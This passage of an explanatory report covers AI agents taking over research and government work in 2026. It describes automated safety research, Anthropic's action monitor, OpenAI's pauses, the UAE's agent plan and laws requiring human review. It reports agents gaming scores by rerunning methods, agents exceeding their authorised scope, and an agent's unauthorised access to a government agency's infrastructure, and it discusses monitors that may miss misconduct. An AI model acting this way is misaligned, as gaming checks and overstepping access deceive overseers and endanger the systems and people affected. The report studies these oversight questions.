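Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and fellow team member Arvind Narayanan had previously argued that AI will spread slowly, so the result suits their view. To guard against some of these problems, the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They also collected predictions from twelve collaborators beforehand. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn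 at least a weak acceptance. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which did not happen.

A more serious limit is that Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Much of that progress may come from trying many small changes to improve a known measure, such as training speed. If so, agents could speed up AI development considerably while remaining poor at choosing research questions.

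### Handing over safety research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on measurable work of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and the agents did well. The aim was to make other models safer, so the study is also evidence that delegation can reduce AI risks. Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic.

The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the model, and the agent tried again.

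A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model refuses 60% of harmful requests before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to do well on several tests at once, so Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero.

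For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unfair, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150, so its score was probably due partly to luck, as the highest of many noisy scores usually is. More surprisingly, in 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that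 chose their own direction.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, chose research directions well in this study and badly in the one by Kirgis and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that people had already done the hardest part here by picking the behaviours and building the tests, so an agent could find out within the hour whether an idea worked. Christiano's worry about AI that is much better at reaching measurable goals than at getting people what they want applies to safety research too, where no tests exist for failures that nobody has yet discovered. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that some failures may appear only during days of work by an agent, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

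Agents sometimes tried to cheat. Of 1,601 proposed methods, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 (2.4%), most of which repeated an earlier method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the cheating detector ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it could have missed tricks that neither would recognize as cheating. The agents also made little effort to avoid detection.

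Another experiment came close to letting an AI system prepare its successor. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison probably overstates Sonnet 5's success, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same score the researchers used to judge its work, and the score covers only the ten chosen behaviours.

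Raj reports that in one week in July 2026, safety research accounted for about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

### Noticing that something is wrong

People can take back work they have delegated to AI only if somebody notices in time that they should. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, far too many for people to watch. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent can carry it out, and another system examines the records afterwards. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions from that month and found that the first monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

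The monitoring also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, go to a person. Researchers also supervise the tasks they assign, but Anthropic has delegated most of the search for dangerous behaviour to the monitor. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor misses much of what they do.

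### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI twice discovered that its agents had acted outside their authorised scope, and each time it stopped some of its work. Between the two stoppages, it restricted the use of Astra, its most advanced line of models, for a different reason. OpenAI itself described the first stoppage and the restriction. The details of the second stoppage come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

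| Reason | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first discovery | The service that ran its training, on 20 July, and later reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Briefly for the service, two weeks for the reinforcement learning | Some work resumed under stricter controls, and some stayed paused |
| Early evidence, on 7 August, that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Work on Astra outside more secure research environments | No end date given | Work on Astra continued on a smaller scale, and other models got more computing power |
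| The second discovery, in September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October, after security repairs |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. Much of an agent's skill comes from this stage, so a company that wanted better agents gave up a lot by stopping it.

OpenAI made all three decisions itself, on evidence from its own systems. It also decided when the work was safe to resume. Before restarting in October, it had teams of AI agents test its new defences, and they found flaws that nobody had known about. This was probably more thorough than human testing alone. But the people who approved the restart relied on AI agents for part of their evidence, and any flaw the agents overlooked would have made the restart look safer than it was.

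METR and Redwood Research provided a limited outside check. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The August restrictions show how a company can cut back one kind of work while doing almost as much work overall. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra in the training it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI sensibly concludes that discussions about slowing AI down should also consider where the freed computing power goes.

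### Would the next pause be as easy?

The pauses support the view that people can delegate a great deal and stay in charge. By August, OpenAI's agents were running for three times as many hours as its staff worked, yet managers had been able to shut down the training service after they learned of the problem. In September, they went further and stopped using their most capable models internally for 11 days. The company did not need a court or regulator to force either pause, whereas the recipients of Robodebt notices needed that kind of outside intervention. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's test, control is permanently lost only if no realistic means of revision remains, and OpenAI clearly had one.

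Yet OpenAI stopped under favourable conditions. People still chose the research priorities, so they could change them without relying on an AI system to tell them what they were. The company also had its own reasons to fix the problem, since agents that exceed their authority can damage their developer's systems and reputation. Managers would have much less reason to stop if agents made research faster while leaving staff less and less able to follow it.

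The 11-day pause also gave competitors little time to catch up. If a company were three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival kept working, the company would lose about an eighth of its lead in an 11-day pause, while a six-month pause would leave it three months behind. The Next Web reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company would only change who leads. Anthropic wants a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and check that the others had done so.

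In September 2026, leaders of the main American AI companies were unusually open about wanting development to slow. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes a similar appeal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also wanted government regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged a slower pace too, but argued that companies could manage it themselves. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI paused while its closest rival was calling for restraint, but nothing obliged either company to keep to it.

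It is unclear how much the rivals' caution mattered. OpenAI might well have stopped for 11 days anyway, because continuing would have been reckless whatever Anthropic did. There is therefore a strong case that people can stop briefly after an obvious failure, but the events of 2026 provide almost no evidence that they can stop for a long time when their company would lose its lead.

A company can also pause its agents more easily than it can return their work to people. During a two-week halt it can wait for the agents to come back, but to do without them it would need people who could do the work. OpenAI's research still depends on human judgement, and the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that this was necessary in mid-2026. But some of the supporting skills are already getting less use. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments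 had gone wrong. Fewer people came as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Its members now improve other systems, which is a better use of their time as long as the agents keep working.

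## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half its government on AI agents

Researchers at OpenAI handed work to agents gradually, as the agents became able to do it. The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) instead set its ministries a deadline, announcing in April 2026 that half of its sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The target applies to the federal government; each of the seven emirates also has its own government. The country's leaders chose this openly, so it is not delegation by default. But a minister hurrying to meet the deadline may hand over decisions without considering whether an agent should make them.

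### What counts as half

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, promised agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the state news agency WAM in *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026). He also said the government would assess ministers partly on how quickly they made the change. In May the Cabinet told each ministry to form a team, led by its minister, to carry out the change. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026) reports that these teams also set the targets and indicators. Ministers may therefore be judged partly by measures their own teams chose.

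The wording later became less ambitious. The strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). An agent can support work without making decisions, for example by summarising a file for an official. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, says 50% is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists.

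None of these announcements explains how to count the half, and the method could matter a great deal. Suppose a ministry runs ten services that handle 100,000 applications a year, including 60,000 renewals of one kind of permit. If agents take over only the renewals, they handle 10% of the services but 60% of the applications. If they instead take over the five smallest services, which together receive 15,000 applications, they handle 50% of the services but 15% of the applications. Neither percentage measures how many decisions the agents make.

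In October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said the target came from a review of all government services. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he said officials found that about 70% of services could tolerate some use of AI and considered the risk of a mistake too high in the other 30%. If the target means half of all services, agents will have to play a part in five of every seven services that officials consider suitable.

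The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have each set a higher target of converting 75%, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. The ministry's figure covers its operations and specialised functions as well as its services, so these targets do not necessarily conflict with the 70% limit. But they make it more important to know which tasks the two institutions have ruled out converting.

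Al Olama also announced a "red line" that forbids agents from making decisions that could affect a person's livelihood. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that he gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task. Many government decisions are harder to classify. For example, a late customs exemption might cost a large importer very little but ruin a small one.

An August workshop for more than 100 officials began work on the government's own planning. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) lists strategy, foresight and policies among its seven areas, and quotes the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", which does not specify which policy questions an agent may decide.

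### What was working by the end of November

The first four federal agents, launched in May, mostly help staff. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes one that helps check data in tax audits and another that finds information for employees who answer the public. The other two work on procurement and technical support. Also in May, the Cabinet approved a first list of services for conversion, grouped into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. WAM's report does not name the individual services.

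| System | Purpose | Status by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four federal agents | Help staff with tax audits, procurement, enquiries and technical support | Launched in May |
| Ajman's licence agent | Renews trade licences in one emirate | First renewal completed in July |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Analyses policies and laws, and makes recommendations to ministers | Unveiled in September |
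| Agent control tower | Logs what federal agents do | Already built, according to Al Olama in October |
| FedAI | Gives federal bodies a shared platform for building and running agents | Cabinet approved its launch in November |
| Mira | Carries out government services for the public | Demonstrated in November, due to open in March 2027 |

The only completed transaction in the table belongs to the government of Ajman, which the federal target does not cover. Mira, the most ambitious federal service, had only been demonstrated. The UAE had built a good deal in seven months, but the public evidence did not show that agents were making a large share of federal decisions.

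The government also plans to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. In November it enlisted nine technology companies to help, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). The training should help officials direct agents and perhaps spot their mistakes, but it won't necessarily preserve the skills they would need to do the work without agents. Some of the companies providing it also sell AI services.

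### Renewing a residence permit

Renewing a residence permit shows where the important decisions lie. Suppose a woman who lives in the UAE wants to renew her husband's permit through Mira. The steps below follow Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026), which is based on an official guide. The service has not yet opened.

1. She asks Mira to renew the permit, or Mira reminds her that it is about to expire.
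2. Mira gathers the data and documents that the government already holds and asks for anything missing.
3. She checks the details and confirms the request. Mira can pay the fee only if she approves.
4. Mira submits the application. The authority responsible may have to step in at this point.
5. Mira follows the application until it is complete.

Her husband may also need a medical examination. When Dubai announced an earlier online renewal system, Al Amir (2025) reported in *Dubai reveals plan to enable visa renewals online in minutes* that applicants still had to have one first.

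The official guide says that the decision remains with the user. She decides whether to apply and pay, but the state decides whether her husband may stay. Requiring her consent protects her from an unwanted transaction but gives her no control over the state's decision. The guide does not make clear whether an official would make that decision or whether software could grant a simple renewal automatically.

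The launch demonstration left the same question open. Mira issued a residence visa for a family's driver, according to Khaleej Times' *From passports to grades to doctor visits, Mira will handle it all* (2026). It also told a business owner that 18 of his workers' permits would soon expire and that he could renew 14 immediately. The article does not explain what would happen to the other four, which are more revealing because someone might have to use judgement or refuse.

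A person who loses a residence permit can also lose their job and home, so refusing a renewal would seem to cross Al Olama's red line. If the government applies that rule strictly, an agent could approve a renewal but only an official could refuse one. The official would still need to have time to examine the case and be willing to disagree with the agent's analysis. An agent could also do harm without refusing anything. If it kept returning an application because of a missing document, the permit might expire before any official had looked at the case.

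The guide does not describe how to appeal. People may be able to use existing complaint and appeal routes for decisions they receive through Mira, but they would need to know who made the decision and why. Aben Pagar, a consultant at Konexo, argues in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* that every government AI system should have a named owner and that people should be able to challenge the decisions it influences. He thinks Gulf governments have often written good rules but are still working out how to apply them day to day.

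People can use the existing government channels until their service joins Mira. Officials expect all services to join before the end of 2027. Keeping some of the existing channels open afterwards would give applicants another way to reach an official, and would keep some staff in practice in case the government later had to withdraw the agents.

Ajman's trade licence renewal is the closest working example. The agent notifies a business before its licence expires, then checks whether the renewal depends on an expired commercial lease. If so, it guides the owner through renewing the lease first. The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (2026) calls the transaction "fully automated". But Ajman's digital department describes "human oversight where required", according to Gulf News' *Ajman launches UAE's first Agentic AI service to renew trade licences*.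 A fuller Arabic account in Al Bayan (2026) reports that the customer makes the decision at each main step. One successful renewal shows that the system can handle a straightforward case, but not whether it can handle a disputed lease or a refused licence.

### Albania's minister and Estonia's identities

In September 2025 Albania gave an AI system a grander title. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, previously an assistant on the government's website, as a minister who would take charge of public procurement. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running this "virtual minister", so a human still had to answer for it. The title is not evidence that Diella has chosen the winner of any tender. Diella would have real authority only if officials routinely accepted its choices, which they could do just as easily if it were called an assistant.

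Estonia's plan is more modest. Its government wants to give AI agents digital identities so that it can track their decisions, according to Aldane (2026) in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, Evin McMullen, who runs the company AmanTrue and may have a commercial interest in such systems, proposes that each identity link an agent to an accountable person or institution and to a mandate with limits and an end date. The government could withdraw the mandate at any time.

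For example, a mandate might let an agent approve permit renewals until 31 December but not refuse them. If the agent tried to refuse one, the permit system would reject the instruction. With only a log, the refusal would go through and someone would have to find it later. But even a perfect identity system would not give the applicant a right to have the decision changed.

The UAE's control tower is mainly a log. Every federal AI agent must connect to it, and both people and other agents audit the records. Al Olama says it records each agent's "thoughts" as well as its actions. The record of thoughts may be less useful than the record of actions, because an AI system's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its choice.

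*Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, describes systems in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. The group's members are government representatives from several countries, writing in their own name and not for the OECD. They think agents' abilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe, secure and trustworthy. People's control over such systems depends on how well they set the boundaries. In the UAE, the main boundaries are the excluded 30% of services and the rule about livelihoods, and officials have described both only in outline.

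### Faster services, weak outside checks

The Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology makes the clearest claims about speed. It says it has cut some transactions from five days to five minutes, according to Gulf News' *Meet Mira*, and saves about 14,600 working hours a year. At 1,800 hours per employee, that is the work of about eight people. The ministry also removed 275 fields from its forms. Much of this gain may have come from reusing data the government already held, which doesn't require an agent to make a decision.

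The November strategy aims to halve the time that government operations take and to improve "the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%". The second target is hard to interpret. It may mean eliminating nine-tenths of errors, so that an office that now gets 90 out of 100 decisions right would get 99 right. It cannot mean 90% more correct decisions, because that office would then need to get 171 out of 100 right. Checking whether an office had eliminated nine-tenths of its errors would require knowing how many it made before, and the people who lost out might be the only ones who had noticed them.

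Supporters also expect agents to be more consistent than officials. Karan Gupta of the consultancy EY-Parthenon makes this argument in Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026), where most of the experts quoted work for technology or consulting firms. Consistency helps when two officials would treat the same application differently. But a consistent system also applies a bad rule to everyone, as Robodebt did in Australia, until somebody outside the department forces it to stop.

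Outside pressure is weaker in the UAE. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* warns that the agents will face little oversight in a country "without democratic checks and with limited press freedom". The audits Al Olama describes could find many errors, perhaps more quickly than a court would, but they are less likely than a court to challenge a policy the government wants, because the government runs the agents and oversees the audits.

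McMullen recommends records that an auditor can verify without relying on the agent or its supplier. Her example is from June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind a statistics website of Services Australia, the government's benefits agency. The agency learned of it only in September, from OpenAI. A log like the UAE's might help in such a case if it covered the systems an intruder could reach as well as the government's own agents.

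The UAE's leaders have reasons to want good services. They measure public satisfaction, and they compete for foreign investors and workers who could go elsewhere. They should therefore notice if a system is slow or often fails. They are much less likely to notice if it pleases nearly everyone but wrongly refuses a few hundred people, especially if those people have to leave the country.

At the same October event as Al Olama, Gabon's digital minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, called for permission levels for agents and a way to reverse their actions. He also said that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm it causes, according to WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026). That principle prevents an official from blaming the software, but it helps an applicant only if another body can enforce it against the institution.

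### Who would gain power

So far, the plan seems more likely to strengthen the people who direct the agents than to transfer power to AI. The leaders set the target, can change it, and decide which services to exclude. Now their instructions pass through thousands of officials, who can question an order or be slow to carry it out. Agents could apply a new instruction everywhere on the same day, and the leaders could use the control tower to check whether they had. This is close to the concentration of power that worries Greenblatt and Davidson, and to the argument about states that no longer need their citizens.

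Technology companies may also gain some influence. The government wants to run at least 90% of its models and systems on its own secure infrastructure, which would make it harder for a supplier to cut off access or see confidential data. But the government would still depend on default judgements shaped by whoever trained the models, as Park's work on business decisions suggests.

The Cabinet AI Advisor could shift power to AI more directly. Its 32 specialised assistants assess proposals, compare them with past decisions and foreign practice, and present a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). It will also monitor how ministries carry out the decisions. Ministers could then depend on the same system for their options and for much of the evidence about whether the chosen option worked.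 Real authority would then move to the system, or to the people who tell it what the national priorities are, even though ministers kept formal authority.

To test whether this had happened, officials could prepare their own recommendations on a random sample of proposals before seeing the system's, and ministers could then compare the two without knowing which was which. This would be a better test than the rate at which ministers accept the system's recommendations, since they might accept nearly all of them because the advice was good.

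## Laws that require a human decision, and whether the human decides

A UAE minister has promised that AI agents will not take decisions affecting a person's livelihood, but so far this is not law. The European Union, the UK and California have put similar rules into law. These laws differ in which decisions they cover and how much they require of the person involved, but all of them assume that a person who takes part in a decision can change it. Experiments only partly support that assumption, and aviation regulators concluded that people should follow the machine's instructions.

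### What the four laws require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously, for example by denying them credit. Organisations may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can put their case, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

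A company might try to escape the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the software proposes. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities rules this out, at least on paper, because the clerk must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. Although the lenders had formal authority over each loan, the court looked at who had real authority. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the ride-hailing company Uber was fined €825 million over automated decisions of the kind Article 22 restricts.

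In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the right in Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision it needed for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise text among the member states that appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October, but talks with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament also has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

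Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. It requires that a person be able to overrule the system, but generally not that a person make the decision. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reverse an output and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 generally requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

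High-risk systems were due to meet these rules from 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted changes to the AI Act on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* shows that the Council and the Parliament agreed on these dates in April.

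The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since largely reversed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. It must tell them about the decision and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The act also lets a minister specify in regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement.

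California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is the narrowest of the four laws. It covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What a person must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Take a meaningful part, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, intervene on request | In force, unchanged |
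| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Uses of high-risk AI systems | Oversee the system, with the ability to overrule or stop it | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | In most cases, intervene only if the person affected asks | In force since February 2026 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroborate the system's output if the employer relies primarily on it | Signed, but applies only from 1 July 2027 |

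Only two of the four laws were in force in December 2026, and the newer one had made it easier to make decisions without a human.

### A manager and a timecard

California's law describes the reviewer's task in more detail than the others. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

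The usefulness of the review could depend on whether the reviewer looks beyond the data the system used. In an example from the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, a system flags an employee as chronically absent based on her timecards. The reviewer opens her file, sees that she is on protected leave, and stops the dismissal. A reviewer who checked only the timecards would have confirmed every absence. The law seems to allow that weaker check, which Robodebt's calculations would also have passed.

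The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined. An employer could claim that its managers treat the score as one factor among several, but it would have to prove this, whereas under Robodebt the person affected had to prove the machine wrong. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

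The penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a careful review costs an employer $100 in staff time. Skipping reviews is then cheaper if the employer expects to pay the penalty for fewer than one in five of those it skips. The risk of damages and legal fees changes that calculation. The earlier version of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

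Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in 2025, calling its restrictions "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also argued that forthcoming privacy regulations would address some of the same issues. The vetoed bill would have applied to hiring, promotion and job assignments, and to contractors as well as employees, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 does not require anyone to look at a job application that software has rejected.

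PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another of California's new laws, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. The law protects patients only if doctors still judge independently after seeing the AI's answer.

### Doctors with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and all could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, while the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

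The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and their training had covered how to evaluate an AI system's output critically, but neither fully protected them from bad advice. However, the trial was small and used written cases, and an error rate of one in two is much higher than a hospital would tolerate. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without the system.

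The extra effort of correcting an AI may give a tired or hurried reviewer another reason to agree with it. In the large annotation experiment, participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An employer creates the same difference in effort by requiring a written justification when a manager overrules the software but nothing when she accepts its output.

Explanations may help less than the AI Act's emphasis on understanding the system suggests. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that a participant's values favoured but justified it with a competing value. The second appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite option, and the third matched on both. Participants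 most often wanted to consult the second adviser (40% of the time). This suggests that people can like an adviser for how it argues, even if its conclusion goes against their values. However, participants may have wanted a sympathetic challenge, and the study did not test whether they would have followed the advice.

People who ask a chatbot for private advice already have complete formal authority over what to do next, so a law requiring a human decision would not help them if the chatbot distorted their judgement. In a January 2026 study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that about 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild cases were much more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. If an assistant handled 60 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 6,000 would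 mean 10,000 conversations a day with a severe potential to distort actions.

### When a veto adds mistakes

Reviewers can also go wrong by trusting the AI too little. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

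Most of those experiments used older and narrower systems than today's, and later trials with doctors had more varied results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly more than the 74% of those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In 2025, a second trial by Goh and other colleagues tested decisions about treatment and care instead of diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

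*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), by Everett and colleagues, tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. The AI and each of 70 clinicians diagnosed a case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial could not reliably distinguish this from either combined result. A good procedure can therefore remove much of the loss that Vaccaro and her co-authors found. None of these trials shows that the doctors added anything to the AI's answer, though written cases leave out what a doctor learns by examining a patient.

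Simple arithmetic explains why a veto may become harmful as AI improves. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of these errors, but also overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If the reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions, the results are:

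| Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 5.5% |

This reviewer helps as long as the system gets more than about 9% of its decisions wrong. Below that error rate, she adds more mistakes than she removes, even though her skill has not changed. A law requiring her to review every decision would then make the average decision worse.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If each of the system's errors does a hundred times as much harm as one of the reviewer's, the reviewer nearly halves the total harm even when the system is wrong 1% of the time. A veto is therefore easier to justify where a system's rare failures are disastrous and a mistaken override does little harm, such as delaying a payment by a day.

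### Two aircraft over Überlingen

The strongest case against a human veto comes from aviation. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS computers exchange signals and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

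A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two workstations while his main telephone line was out of service, was late to notice that two aircraft were on a collision course. He told the Russian crew of one to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb, but they followed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own TCAS, which instructed them to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

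The rules at the time did not make clear whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, revised its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller may not interfere until the pilots report that the conflict is over.

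A veto is especially dangerous here because TCAS depends on coordination. A pilot who climbs when told to descend may meet another aircraft that is climbing as instructed. If each pilot overruled the system one time in ten, at least one of the two would do so in 19% of encounters. A pilot might correctly judge that a different manoeuvre would be safer if the other aircraft held its course, and still cause a collision because the other aircraft was manoeuvring too.

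### Why obedience worked in the cockpit

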